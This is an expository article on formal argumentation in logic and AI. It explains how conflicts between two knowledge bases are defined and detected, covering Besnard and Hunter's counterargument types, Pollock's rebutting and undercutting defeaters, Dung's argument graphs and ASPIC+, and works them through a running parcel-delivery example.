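# Counterarguments in formal argumentation: how conflicts between two knowledge bases are defined and detected

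## What it means for two knowledge bases to conflict

Formal argumentation, a field between logic and artificial intelligence, studies how reasons for and against a claim interact and how a computer can work out which claims remain acceptable. Its basic unit is the argument, a set of premises together with a claim that follows from them. A counterargument is an argument that conflicts with another. Textbooks usually start with a single knowledge base that contains contradictions, from which a program builds the arguments on every side.

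Two agents with separate knowledge bases can disagree even when each knowledge base is consistent. This can happen, for example, between a planning program and the person who depends on its plan. Before the program can explain itself to that person or settle the dispute, it must find the point of disagreement. This requires a definition of conflict, and existing definitions give different answers even on very small examples.

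### Knowledge bases and entailment

*Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (Corea, Kampik and Potyka, 2025) defines a knowledge base as a finite set of formulas. The formulas here belong to propositional logic, where letters stand for statements that are true or false, and the signs ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and → ("if … then") build formulas from them. In classical logic, a conditional x→y is false only when x is true and y is false.

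Take a delivery. The machine that plans it holds

KB_M = {p, q, p∧q→r}

where p means that the road is open, q that the van's fuel gauge reads full, and r that the parcel arrives today. The person waiting for the parcel holds

KB_P = {s, s→¬r, t}

where s means that the depot is on strike and t that the gauge is faulty. The middle formula rules out an arrival today if there is a strike.

Five letters allow 32 assignments of true and false. An assignment that makes every formula in a set true is a model of the set. A set entails a formula if the formula is true in all of the set's models, and a set is consistent if it has at least one model. KB_M has four models, in which p, q and r are true and s and t can each be true or false. KB_P also has four, in which s and t are true, r is false, and p and q can each be either. Both bases are therefore consistent, but the machine's entails that the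 parcel arrives today and the person's entails that it does not.

An inconsistent set of formulas entails every formula, because it has no models and so no model can be a counterexample. The same result follows from a short derivation. If a set entails both x and ¬x, then x gives "x or y", and combining this with ¬x gives y, whatever y is. Combining two conflicting bases and asking what follows is therefore useless, since the union entails that the parcel arrives, that it doesn't, and every other formula as well.

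### Arguments

Argumentation handles inconsistent information by reasoning from well-chosen parts of it. In *Logical Argumentation*, Besnard and Hunter (2008) define an argument as a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩, where Φ is the support and α the claim. The support must be consistent, entail the claim, and be minimal, so that no smaller part of it entails the claim. The information from which the support is drawn need not be consistent and may even include the beliefs of several agents with different opinions.

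Besnard and Hunter use a dispute about whether John Slaney was in St-Malo to show why an argument's support must be consistent. Two statements in the dispute sound harmless but contradict each other. One denies that if Robin is right, then Quiniou is right too, and the other denies that if Slaney was in St-Malo, then Robin is right. Denying a conditional means asserting its first half and rejecting its second, so the first statement implies that Robin is right and the second that Robin is wrong. Together they entail any claim, including that the speaker is the Pope, and without the consistency condition they would count as an argument for it. The support must also be minimal, which means it contains no unnecessary premises. For example, someone who is retiring, and who must quit their job if they retire, has an argument for quitting, and the premises should not include that they like paprika.

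The delivery yields three arguments that matter:

- A = ⟨{p, q, p∧q→r}, r⟩: the road is open and the gauge reads full, so the parcel arrives today.
- B = ⟨{s, s→¬r}, ¬r⟩: the depot is on strike, so it does not.
- T = ⟨{t}, t⟩: the gauge is faulty.

T looks odd, since its only premise is also its claim, but it meets all three conditions.

Besnard and Hunter also prove that the three conditions are equivalent to a single condition. ⟨Φ, α⟩ is an argument exactly when Φ ∪ {¬α} is minimally inconsistent, meaning that the set is inconsistent but becomes consistent when any one member is removed. For A, that set is {p, q, p∧q→r, ¬r}.

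### What a consistency check finds

The most obvious test for conflict between two agents is whether their knowledge bases are consistent together. Corea and colleagues use the fact that the union of two bases is inconsistent exactly when they share no model. In the delivery example, r is true in every model of KB_M and false in every model of KB_P, so the two bases share no model and their union is inconsistent.

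Their paper makes this comparison under encryption, for agents who are not allowed to show each other their formulas. Each agent learns only whether there is a conflict. The paper also gives a finer measure of conflict, the smallest number of letters that must be treated as both true and false to make all the formulas acceptable. In the delivery example this number is one, because treating r that way is enough. Any one of p, q or s would also work, so the number measures the size of the conflict but does not identify who is wrong.

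To locate the conflict one needs the minimal inconsistent sets of the union. There is only one:

{p, q, p∧q→r, s, s→¬r}

Each of its five formulas is necessary, because removing any one leaves four that have a model. Without p, for example, the road may be closed, and without s there may be no strike. The sixth formula, t, is not in the set because its letter appears nowhere else in either base, so it can't help produce a contradiction. *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement* (2015) calls a formula that belongs to no minimal inconsistent set a "free formula" and describes such formulas as harmless, because deleting them doesn't change the measured inconsistency.

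A form of Craig's interpolation theorem implies that if two consistent bases are inconsistent together, then one base entails some formula, built only from their shared vocabulary, and the other entails its negation. The machine's base and the person's base share only the letter r, and they conflict over r. The machine's base has no letter for the state of the gauge.

A consistency check therefore detects a conflict between A and B but none between A and T. The supports of A and T can all be true together: the road is open, the gauge reads full, the gauge is faulty, and the parcel still arrives. Some systems define counterarguments by this test. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterargument between two agents' bases as one whose premises are jointly inconsistent with the other argument's premises, so T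 is not a counterargument to A. Yet a sensible person, told that the parcel will come because the gauge reads full, would want to point out that the gauge is faulty.

### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The person may have left out a premise, as people often do when it is obvious. Besnard and Hunter's definition requires such premises to be stated. "Chemnitz can't host the Olympics because it's a small city" becomes an argument only with the added premise that a small city is not a major one. What premise would have to be added for the gauge?

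The premise can't be t→¬q, that a faulty gauge does not read full, because this one does read full. The premise t→¬r, that a faulty gauge means no parcel today, claims too much, because the tank may well be full. The person might then try to deny the machine's rule, with t→¬(p∧q→r). But as the St-Malo quarrel shows, denying a conditional is a stronger claim than it seems. The new premise would commit the person to saying that, if the gauge is faulty, the road is open, the gauge reads full and the parcel does not arrive. The person only wanted to say that the reading is no longer a good reason to expect the parcel.

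John Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) distinguishes conclusive reasons, which logically entail their conclusions, from prima facie reasons, which only create a presumption in favour of theirs. Further information can defeat a prima facie reason in two ways. If P is a prima facie reason for Q, a *rebutting defeater* is a reason for denying Q, and an *undercutting defeater* is a reason for doubting that, in this case, P would be true only if Q were true.

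Pollock's example is an object that looks red, which is a reason to think that it is red. Then one learns that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. This attacks the connection between looking red and being red, but it is not evidence that the object is some other colour, since red things look red under red light too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the underlying idea to Roderick Chisholm, who argued in the 1950s that appearances give good but defeasible reasons for beliefs about the world. According to *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Pollock distinguished the two kinds of defeater in 1970. He worked out a formal system in 1979 but held it back until 1987 because he did not think anyone would be interested.

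In these terms the strike is a rebutting defeater and the faulty gauge an undercutting one. That description depends on reading the machine's rule as a prima facie reason, something like "an open road and a full reading are grounds to expect the parcel". If the rule is a classical conditional, the inference from A's premises to its claim can't fail, and anyone who rejects the claim has to reject a premise. Besnard and Hunter's counterarguments accordingly contradict an argument's premises or its claim. Pollock left out attacks on premises altogether, because he wanted to know what one may infer from a consistent body of information. (Besnard and Hunter also use the word "undercut", for an attack on premises, which is a different thing from Pollock's undercutting defeater.)

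The tutorial *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* uses a standard workaround within classical logic, adding to a rule an assumption of normality that a counterargument can contradict. The machine would replace its old rule with p∧q∧g→r and also hold g, "the gauge works". If the person holds t→¬g, then g, t and t→¬g form a second minimal inconsistent set, and the check detects the faulty gauge.

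This works only because whoever wrote the machine's base thought of gauges beforehand and the person's base uses the same letter for them. A flat tyre or a lost driver would each need another assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the general point that nobody can list all the exceptions to a law that holds only for the most part, because nobody has met them all yet. A catch-all assumption, "conditions are normal", shortens the list, but somebody must still give the person's base a premise that a faulty gauge is abnormal.

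### Argument graphs

Once we know which arguments attack which, we still have to decide which ones to accept. Most later work builds on the answer in Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung wanted to give a scientific account of the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". He represents the arguments as a graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack, and ignores what the arguments contain.

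In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue over whose government is blocking negotiations. The first says that the other's government does not recognize theirs. The second replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, which would excuse not recognizing it. As a graph, the first two arguments attack each other and the third attacks the second. If the faulty gauge counts as an attack, the delivery example has the same structure, with A and B attacking each other and T attacking A.

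A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. {B, T} is conflict-free, but {A, B} is not. A set *defends* an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. {T} defends B because T attacks A, which is B's only attacker. Dung calls a conflict-free set *admissible* if it defends all its members. {A} is not admissible because B and T both attack A, and A attacks only B.

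An extension is a set of arguments that one may accept together, and Dung defines several kinds. The *grounded* extension is the cautious one. One builds it by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks and adding whatever the set defends until there is nothing left to add. In the delivery example, this adds T first and then B. A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

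Erasing the arrow from T to A changes the outcome:

| | T attacks A | T does not attack A |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded extension | {T, B} | {T} |
| Preferred extensions | {T, B} | {T, A} and {T, B} |
| Stable extensions | {T, B} | {T, A} and {T, B} |

With the arrow, every kind of extension accepts B and excludes A. Removing it leaves A and B deadlocked, so A goes from "overruled" to only "defensible", in the terms of Prakken (2018), in *Argument*. A cautious reasoner who uses the grounded extension then accepts neither, while one who picks a preferred extension may accept either.

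Pollock held that if two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and there is no other evidence, one should believe neither. He said that reasoners who choose at random are "just wrong". Dung showed that Pollock's 1987 system amounts to accepting the grounded extension, provided that no argument defeats itself.

Preferred and stable extensions coincide in both versions of the delivery example, but not always. For example, three witnesses might accuse one another in a cycle, with Albert saying that Bob is unreliable, Bob saying the same of Carole, and Carole of Albert. Each witness's argument can be defended only by another that it conflicts with, so the only preferred extension is the empty set. The empty set attacks nothing, so there is no stable extension. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, but it may have no stable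 extension. Dung argued against the common opinion that the lack of a stable extension must indicate a bug in the knowledge base.

None of these methods can add an arrow that the definition of attack leaves out. Suppose the strike is called off, so the person's base shrinks to {t}. The two bases are now jointly consistent. If arrows are defined by joint inconsistency, there are none, and A belongs to every extension. The conclusion that the parcel arrives today then stands, and the person who knows the gauge is broken has no counterargument. With an arrow from T to A, the only extension of any kind is {T}. The machine's conclusion then loses its support and no other conclusion replaces it, which is the effect an undercutting defeater should have.

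## Besnard and Hunter: counterarguments that contradict premises or claims

Besnard and Hunter derive the attacks between arguments by checking whether the claim of one argument contradicts the premises or the claim of another, whereas in Dung's graphs, the attacks are given. They published this theory, which uses classical logic throughout, in 2001 and set it out at length in their 2008 book *Elements of Argumentation*, which contains the chapter *Logical Argumentation*.

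### Five kinds of counterargument

One example in the book is a quarrel about whether to publish details of a politician's private life. Let m stand for "Simon Jones is a Member of Parliament", e for "Jones has just resigned from the House of Commons", and k for "we need to keep quiet about Jones's private life". The knowledge base is

{m, m→¬k, e, e→¬m, ¬m→k}

The first two formulas give an argument for publishing, ⟨{m, m→¬k}, ¬k⟩. One reply is that Jones has resigned, so is no longer an MP. A longer reply is that we also need to keep quiet about people who are not MPs, so we need to keep quiet about Jones.

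In the general definitions, ⟨Φ, α⟩ is the argument under attack and ⟨Ψ, β⟩ is the argument that attacks it. The sign ⊢ means "entails" and ≡ means "is logically equivalent to".

| Kind | Condition on the attacker's claim β | A claim that meets it in the Jones case |
|---|---|---|
| Defeater | β ⊢ ¬(φ₁∧…∧φₙ) for some φ₁, …, φₙ in Φ | e∧¬m: Jones has resigned and is not an MP |
| Undercut | β ≡ ¬(φ₁∧…∧φₙ) for some φ₁, …, φₙ in Φ | ¬m: Jones is not an MP |
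| Direct undercut | β ≡ ¬φ for a single φ in Φ | ¬m again |
| Canonical undercut | β ≡ ¬(φ₁∧…∧φₙ), where φ₁, …, φₙ are all of Φ | ¬(m∧(m→¬k)): the two premises are not both true |
| Rebuttal | β ≡ ¬α | k: we need to keep quiet |

"Defeater" is a technical term here and does not cover Pollock's undercutting defeaters. Hunter (2018), in *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation*, traces rebuttals to Pollock, direct undercuts to work by Elvang-Gøransson, Cayrol and others in the 1990s, and the remaining undercuts to the 2001 theory. In the book, the premises in a canonical undercut's claim must also follow a fixed order, so that the same denial isn't written in several ways.

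Direct and canonical undercuts are both undercuts, and every undercut is a defeater. If an argument has only two premises, like the Jones argument, any undercut of it must be direct or canonical, but with three premises an undercut can be neither. Hunter gives the example of an argument that a flight is good because it is low-cost, it is luxurious, and flights that are both are good. The counterargument that a flight can't be both denies the first two premises together without specifying which one is false.

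*Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* (Arieli, Borg and colleagues, 2021) lists further variants and drops the requirement that a support be consistent and minimal. An argument can then have contradictory premises. Under one of the paper's rules, an argument with no premises can attack one with contradictory premises, since logic alone shows that those premises are not all true.

### How rebuttals and undercuts differ

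Besnard and Hunter prove that every rebuttal of an argument's claim is also a defeater of its premises. Because the premises Φ entail the claim α, at least one member of Φ must be false if α is false. A rebuttal's claim is equivalent to ¬α, so it entails that the members of Φ are not all true, which is the condition for a defeater. For example, if we do need to keep quiet about Jones, then either Jones is not an MP or the rule about MPs is wrong.

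This step infers a false premise from a false conclusion, and not every logic allows it. Hunter also describes a "simple logic" in which rules work only forwards. One of his examples has two arguments: there is a budget deficit, so the government should cut spending, and the economy is weak, so it should not. In simple logic, only the two claims conflict. In classical logic, anyone who accepts the argument from the weak economy has to deny either the deficit or the rule that deficits call for cuts. Many people would deny neither and would say that both considerations are real but one outweighs the other. The classical definitions do not allow that answer unless someone rewrites the rules with exceptions.

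The converse fails, since an argument can have defeaters and no rebuttal. In the base {α∧β, ¬β}, the argument ⟨{¬β}, ¬β⟩ defeats ⟨{α∧β}, α⟩, because α∧β is false if β is false. But no consistent part of the base entails ¬α, so the defeated argument has no rebuttal. For example, suppose we conclude that a van was red because a witness reports that it was red and speeding. Evidence that the van was not speeding counts against this argument, although it has no bearing on the colour.

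That result depends on how the information is written. If the base contains α and β as separate formulas, along with ¬β, then the argument for α has α as its only premise and has no counterargument. Both results are arguably reasonable, since a witness who got the speed wrong may be less credible about the colour. But two agents who believe the same things will face different counterarguments if they divide those beliefs into formulas differently.

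An undercut can agree with the claim of the argument it attacks. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* gives the example of an argument that a dish contains garlic and garlic spoils a dish, so the dish is not good. The undercut is that the dish is not good and contains no garlic, so it contains no garlic. Its claim contradicts a premise of the first argument, but its support includes the first argument's claim that the dish is not good.

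In *Practical First-order Argumentation*, Besnard and Hunter call an undercut "overzealous" when its support entails the claim of the argument it attacks, and they propose deleting such undercuts. In their example, Andrew argues that the new BMW is a luxury car, and his support combines several facts about the car with the claim that Hume is not hard to understand. Basil accepts the facts about the car but says that Hume is hard to understand, so Andrew's support is wrong. Deleting Basil's undercut loses nothing of interest, but deletion is riskier when the reasons matter as well as the conclusion. Someone who knows that the road is closed and that the parcel is coming by train would accept the delivery machine's conclusion that the parcel arrives today but object to its reasoning. Their objection is overzealous by this definition, yet whoever is about to send out the van would want to hear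 it.

### One undercut in place of many

A small base can produce many redundant counterarguments. To reduce their number, Besnard and Hunter compare arguments by their premises and the strength of their claims. An argument ⟨Φ, α⟩ is *more conservative* than ⟨Ψ, β⟩ if Φ ⊆ Ψ and β ⊢ α, meaning that all its premises are also in the other argument and its claim follows from the other's claim. For example, one argument uses the premises "I own a private jet" and "if I own a private jet, I can afford a house in Queens Gardens" to conclude "I can afford a house in Queens Gardens". It is more conservative than an argument that adds the premise "people who can afford such a house are rich" and also concludes "I am rich".

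The book's party example shows what this does for counterarguments. Somebody argues that Paul and Quincy are both going to a party:

⟨{Paul, Quincy}, Paul∧Quincy⟩

It then turns out that Rachel is going, and that if Rachel goes, neither Paul nor Quincy does. Write Ψ for this new pair of premises, {Rachel, Rachel→¬Paul∧¬Quincy}. It supports three counterarguments:

- ⟨Ψ, ¬Paul⟩
- ⟨Ψ, ¬Quincy⟩
- ⟨Ψ, ¬(Paul∧Quincy)⟩

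The last of these is the canonical undercut. It has the same premises as the other two, and its claim follows from either of theirs, so it is more conservative than both. (It also happens to be a rebuttal, but only because the original argument's claim is equivalent to its premises.)

Any defeater can be converted into a canonical undercut in the same way. Suppose ⟨Ψ, β⟩ defeats ⟨Φ, α⟩. Then β entails that the members of some subset of Φ are not all true, and therefore that the members of Φ are not all true. Since Ψ entails β, it entails this as well. Removing any premises from Ψ that this weaker conclusion does not need leaves a consistent, minimal set that supports the canonical undercut with the claim ¬(φ₁∧…∧φₙ). That undercut is more conservative than the original defeater. Besnard and Hunter conclude that the canonical undercuts of an argument represent all its defeaters, and that a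 program can ignore the rest.

An argument can have several canonical undercuts. They all have the same claim, so they can differ only in their supports. If one guest reports that Paul is staying home and another reports that Quincy is, these are separate reasons to think Paul and Quincy won't both come, and neither is more conservative than the other.

The claim of a canonical undercut doesn't pinpoint the fault. "Your premises are not all true" is less useful to the other side than "Quincy isn't coming". The undercut's premises still contain that detail, but a program that shows only the claims would hide it.

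### Why the replies never run out, and how trees cut them off

Any argument that has a defeater leads to an endless series of counterarguments. If ⟨Ψ, β⟩ defeats ⟨Φ, α⟩, then the formulas in Φ and Ψ can't all be true together. Φ therefore implies that the members of Ψ are not all true, and the part of Φ needed for this deduction is the support of an undercut against ⟨Ψ, β⟩. That undercut has an undercut by the same reasoning, and so on.

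In the Jones case, the objection is that Jones is not an MP, because Jones has resigned and resigning ends membership. The reply is that Jones is an MP, so it can't be true both that Jones has resigned and that resigning ends membership. The objector then repeats the objection. Besnard and Hunter compare this to a dairyman and a farmer who argue over whether the chicken or the egg came first. The dairyman says the egg, since the chicken comes from the egg. The farmer says the chicken, since the egg comes from the chicken, and they can go on indefinitely.

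Their remedy is the *argument tree*, which collects the objections to an argument, the objections to those objections, and so on down. Three conditions define it:

1. The root is the argument under examination.
2. No argument may draw all its premises from the arguments above it on the same branch.
3. Below each argument stand all of its canonical undercuts that satisfy condition 2.

Condition 2 makes every branch finite, because each step down must add at least one new formula and the base contains only finitely many. Each node also has finitely many children, because different canonical undercuts of the same argument have different supports and a finite base has finitely many subsets. So every argument tree is finite. The tree for the Jones argument contains only the argument itself and one canonical undercut, with the support {e, e→¬m}.

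The book's largest example concerns the credit risk of a fictional country, Landia. A tree with the unstable government at its root looks like this:

- Landia's government is unstable, which makes the country a credit risk.
  - Landia is a strong democracy and has had a recent election, so its government is not unstable.
  - Landia's currency is strong, so it is not a credit risk.
    - Landia's public spending is excessive, so it is a credit risk.
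      - Landia exports a lot of oil and the oil price is rising, so its spending is not excessive.

The argument that the government is unstable could also be a reply to the argument about the currency, but it is already at the root, so condition 2 excludes it.

Besnard and Hunter warn against reading the last argument on a branch as the winner. Which argument comes last depends on which one the tree starts from. The tree for the dairyman's argument has only the farmer's argument below it, and a tree for the farmer's argument would put the dairyman's last.

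Checking only whether each objection has a reply can also mislead. Suppose someone argues that a parcel will arrive because the road is open. Two critics both say the road is closed, but one adds that there is a flood and the other that there is no flood. The critics' arguments attack each other, so every objection to the root of the tree has an objection below it. But the root belongs to no admissible set in Dung's sense, because any set that defends it against one critic's argument must include the other's, which also attacks the root.

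### Counterarguments and inconsistency

In this theory, if each formula in a base is consistent on its own, then some argument built from the base has a defeater exactly when the base is inconsistent. Under the same condition, all the trees have just one node if and only if the base is consistent.

If ⟨Ψ, β⟩ defeats ⟨Φ, α⟩, then Φ and Ψ are together inconsistent, and since both come from the base, the base is inconsistent. For the converse, take an inconsistent base in which each formula is consistent. It has a minimal inconsistent subset with at least two members. Let φ be one of them. The remaining members are consistent and together entail ¬φ, so they form an argument for ¬φ that rebuts ⟨{φ}, φ⟩.

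The condition on single formulas excludes bases such as {x∧¬x}. That base is inconsistent, but no argument can use its only formula, so there is nothing to attack.

Once the strike is off, the pooled base (the union of the two agents' knowledge bases) is consistent, so no argument in it has a defeater. Every kind of counterargument in the table is a defeater, so there are no rebuttals or undercuts of any kind either. The faulty gauge gives rise to a counterargument only under the earlier workaround, which adds the assumption g ("the gauge works"). The argument ⟨{t, t→¬g}, ¬g⟩ is then a direct undercut.

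### The delivery example

With the strike back on, the machine's argument A is ⟨{p, q, p∧q→r}, r⟩ and the person's argument B is ⟨{s, s→¬r}, ¬r⟩. A and B rebut each other because each one's claim negates the other's. B does not undercut A, because ¬r is not equivalent to the negation of any one of A's premises or of any conjunction of them.

B's support does give a canonical undercut of A:

⟨{s, s→¬r}, ¬(p∧q∧(p∧q→r))⟩

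In words, given the strike, the machine must be wrong about at least one of three things: that the road is open, that the gauge reads full, or that these two together bring the parcel today. This counterargument is more conservative than B because it has the same premises and its claim leaves open the possibility that the road is closed and the parcel arrives anyway.

The machine can use the same five formulas to deny the strike, to deny that a strike stops the parcel, or to deny that both are true. None of these replies adds anything new, so the tree stops at two arguments. An undercut with m premises has at least 2ᵐ − 1 such replies.

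Joint inconsistency, the definition that Vasileiou and colleagues use, is almost equivalent to Besnard and Hunter's definition of a defeater. A defeater's support is always inconsistent with the support it attacks, but its claim must contradict that support too. From the strike and the rule about strikes, the person could also conclude that either the parcel does not arrive today or the gauge is faulty. That claim is compatible with everything in A, so the argument is not a defeater, even though its support is inconsistent with A's. However, whenever two supports are inconsistent with each other, some part of the attacker's support yields a canonical undercut, so a program that looks for canonical undercuts will find the same disagreement.

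### One base for two agents

Besnard and Hunter work with a single knowledge base, in which one argument may combine the beliefs of several agents. With two agents, this assumes that both reveal their formulas, that they mean the same thing by the same letters, and that each lets the other's premises complete its own arguments.

The last assumption produces arguments that nobody holds. In the pooled base of the delivery example, A has seven undercuts, one for each way of choosing one or more of its three premises to deny. The canonical undercut is the only one that the person can build alone. To deny that the road is open takes

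⟨{s, s→¬r, q, p∧q→r}, ¬p⟩

There is a strike, so the parcel won't arrive. If the road were open and the gauge read full, the parcel would arrive. The gauge reads full, so the road must be closed. The machine believes that the road is open, and the person has no view about it. All three direct undercuts of A combine the machine's and the person's beliefs in this way.

The conflict can be found without mixed arguments, however. If two bases are each consistent but their union is not, the union has a minimal inconsistent subset with formulas from both. The formulas from one base then support an argument that the formulas from the other are not all true. This argument is a canonical undercut of any argument whose support is the other base's formulas in that subset, and neither agent has to borrow a premise. Mixed arguments also list possible sources of the conflict, such as the road, which may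 help to repair a plan but don't show what either agent thinks.

Mixed arguments also make it unclear when an exchange should stop. *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments* describes an exchange in which one agent argues from b and b→a to a, and another replies with c and c→¬b. A further argument combines the first agent's b with the second agent's c→¬b to conclude ¬c. The tutorial argues that the dialogue could reasonably end before this argument, and that the field needs principles for choosing which available arguments to include.

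### Leaving out priorities

The 2008 theory gives all formulas equal standing, whoever they come from. The machine's belief about the road counts as much as the person's belief about the strike, so A and B remain deadlocked. Many other systems rank formulas by certainty or by the reliability of their source. Besnard and Hunter argue that a ranking can resolve a conflict, but then the problem is how to find the ranking, which includes explaining where the knowledge about reliability comes from and how to assess and validate it. Reliability also depends on the subject. A depot worker may be an excellent source on strikes but a poor one on road conditions. Besnard and Hunter accept that priorities are sometimes important, but they want a theory that also works without them.

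One objection is that real disputes often depend on where each side's information came from and how recent it is. People who disagree about a delivery will soon ask who reported the strike and how old the traffic data is. If the person read the depot's own announcement this morning and the machine's road report is from yesterday, few people would call the dispute a tie.

Besnard and Hunter partly accommodate the objection in other work. In *Practical First-order Argumentation* they attach a degree to each undercut, which can depend on the source. Their tutorial, *Constructing argument graphs with deductive arguments*, adopts a method by Amgoud and Cayrol in which an attack has no effect if its target is preferred to the attacker. If A and B attack each other and B is preferred, only B's attack remains, and every kind of extension accepts B. The tutorial also supports preferences on practical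 grounds, because without them the graph of all classical arguments becomes complicated even for a base with three formulas.

The original worry is still serious for two separate agents, because a preference order has to come from someone. If the machine ranks its own data first and the person ranks the depot's announcement first, each will find that its own argument wins, and they will disagree about sources as well as about the parcel. An order helps to settle the dispute only if both accept it, or accept someone else's right to impose it.

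## ASPIC+, assumption-based argumentation and DeLP: counterarguments against rules and assumptions

In classical logic, the machine's rule p∧q→r is one of its premises. If the road is open and the gauge reads full, the parcel must arrive, even if the gauge is faulty. Rule-based systems treat such rules as inference steps instead of premises. Some of these steps can fail, so a counterargument can attack a step without denying its premises or conclusion.

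Modgil and Prakken (2017), in *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, illustrate this with an alibi. We went jogging in Holland Park one morning and saw John there. Holland Park is in London, so John was in London. Jan, however, reports meeting John in Amsterdam at about the same time. We then learn that John is a suspect in a robbery in the park that morning, and that Jan is John's friend. The inference from seeing John to his being there can fail, as can the inference from Jan's saying something to its being true, but the inference from being in the park to being in London can't. The friendship makes Jan's word unreliable without being evidence of where John was.

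### Rules, premises and names in ASPIC+

ASPIC+, the framework that Modgil and Prakken describe, grew out of a European Union research project on argumentation. Anyone who uses it has to supply five things:

- *Strict rules*, written φ₁, …, φₙ → φ. If everything on the left is true, then φ is true without exception.
- *Defeasible rules*, written φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ φ. The left-hand side only creates a presumption in favour of φ.
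- A knowledge base in two parts: *axioms*, which nobody may attack, and *ordinary premises*, which are uncertain.
- A *contrary relation*, which lists the formulas that conflict with each formula.
- *Names* for defeasible rules. The name of a rule is a formula meaning that the rule applies in this case.

Strict and defeasible rules aren't formulas, so no argument can have the negation of a rule as its claim, even though a strict rule uses the same arrow as a conditional formula. The name of a defeasible rule is a formula, however, so an argument can have the negation of that name as its claim.

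The contrary relation usually makes r and ¬r conflict with each other, and a user can add pairs that are not negations, such as "x is less than y" and "y is less than x". A conflict can also be one-way. Suppose the machine assumes that the road is open because its records show no closure. A report of a closure counts against that assumption, but the assumption is not evidence against the report. Modgil and Prakken call one formula a *contrary* of another if the conflict is one-way, and a *contradictory* if it is mutual.

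An argument starts from premises and applies rules one after another, so it contains smaller arguments. Besnard and Hunter's requirement that premises be consistent is optional here, and their minimality requirement would do harm because, as Prakken (2025) points out in *Computational Argumentation*, a defeasible rule that uses more information can give a stronger argument. For example, a rule about observations made in ideal conditions is more reliable than a rule about observations in general, even if both lead to the same conclusion.

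### Three kinds of attack

One argument attacks another in ASPIC+ if its conclusion conflicts with one of the following:

- an ordinary premise of the other argument (*undermining*, which resembles Besnard and Hunter's direct undercut);
- the conclusion of a defeasible rule in the other argument, whether that is its final claim or a step on the way (*rebutting*);
- the name of a defeasible rule in the other argument. This is Pollock's undercutting defeater.

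In the delivery example, let p, q, s and t be ordinary premises, and turn the two conditionals into defeasible rules. The person also needs a rule about gauges:

- d₁: p, q ⇒ r
- d₂: s ⇒ ¬r
- d₃: t ⇒ ¬d₁

Argument A now uses d₁ to conclude that the parcel arrives today, and B uses d₂ to conclude that it doesn't, so they rebut each other. T uses the faulty gauge to conclude ¬d₁, which means that an open road and a full reading are no grounds for expecting the parcel in this case. T therefore attacks A, although its conclusion isn't about the parcel. This gives the earlier graph with an arrow from T to A, in which every kind of extension contains T and B and excludes A.

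An argument attacks only through its final conclusion. Suppose the person continues from "the parcel won't come today" to "so I can go out". The longer argument does not attack A, although the part of it that ends in ¬r does. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, defend this by appealing to how people debate. Nobody would answer "Tweety flies" with "Tweety has no wings, because Tweety is a penguin and so does not fly"; the relevant reply is just "Tweety is a penguin and so does not fly". If every continuation of a counterargument were also a counterargument, an argument could have infinitely many attackers. If counterarguments are instead defined by joint inconsistency, the longer argument is one, because its premises and rules still include everything that conflicts with A.

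### When the rules are strict

If the two rules about the parcel allow no exceptions, they become the strict rules p, q → r and s → ¬r. A and B then no longer rebut each other. Anyone who accepts the premises of a strict rule must accept its conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute something earlier in the argument.

ASPIC+ makes this possible if the strict rules are *closed under transposition*. This means that, for each strict rule, the negation of its conclusion together with all but one of its premises yields the negation of the remaining premise. The two delivery rules have three transpositions:

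- q, ¬r → ¬p
- p, ¬r → ¬q
- r → ¬s

The strike gives ¬r, which together with the full reading gives ¬p, that the road is not open. That argument undermines A. A similar argument undermines A at q, and the machine can extend A to ¬s and undermine B. A and B contradict each other about the parcel, but only the premises p, q and s can be attacked, whereas Besnard and Hunter's theory allows attacks on any of the five formulas in the minimal inconsistent set, including the two conditionals. Without the transpositions, nothing would attack A or B, and a reasoner could accept both. T has no target, because strict rules have no names.

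The argument for ¬p combines the person's strike with the machine's gauge reading. Caminada and colleagues (2014), whose objection Prakken recounts, think it wrong to force people into such arguments. In their example, John says that Bob will attend two conferences, AAMAS and IJCAI, because Bob has papers at both. Mary replies that Bob's budget of £1000 covers only one foreign trip. She wants to deny that Bob will attend both, but John reached that conclusion by a strict step from two defeasible conclusions, so ASPIC+ does not let her rebut it directly. She has to argue instead that Bob will attend one conference and therefore not the other, without knowing which. Caminada and colleagues would let people rebut the conclusion of a strict rule if the argument for it uses at least one defeasible rule.

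Making only one side's rule strict gives that side an advantage. If the person's rule is strict and the machine's is defeasible, B rebuts A at r, but A can attack B only at the premise that there is a strike. If that premise is also an axiom, A cannot attack B. In a dispute between two agents, whoever classifies the rules and premises as strict or defeasible decides part of the dispute.

### Preferences and defeat

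An attack shows that two arguments conflict, but a ranking of the arguments can stop it from succeeding. A successful attack is a *defeat*, and only defeats become arrows in the argument graph. An undermining or rebutting attack fails if the attacker ranks strictly below the part of the argument it attacks. If the machine extends A to "somebody should stay at home", B still attacks the longer argument at r, so B is compared with A rather than with the longer argument. The method of Amgoud and Cayrol can't make this distinction because it compares whole arguments.

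An undercutting defeater succeeds whatever the ranking. Modgil and Prakken argue that it already expresses a preference for not drawing the inference. Letting a high rank for A cancel T would contradict that preference. A third argument can still attack T. For example, a mechanic's report that the gauge works would undermine t, and whether that attack succeeds does depend on the ranking.

Suppose everybody ranks A above B. Then B's attack on A fails, and A defeats B. But T still defeats A, which defends B. The grounded extension contains T and B, so B is accepted even though it is the weaker of the two arguments about the parcel.

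A drawback of this treatment is that even a rumour of a faulty gauge defeats A, just as a mechanic's report would, unless someone has an argument against the rumour. The rumour's weakness matters only once such an argument exists.

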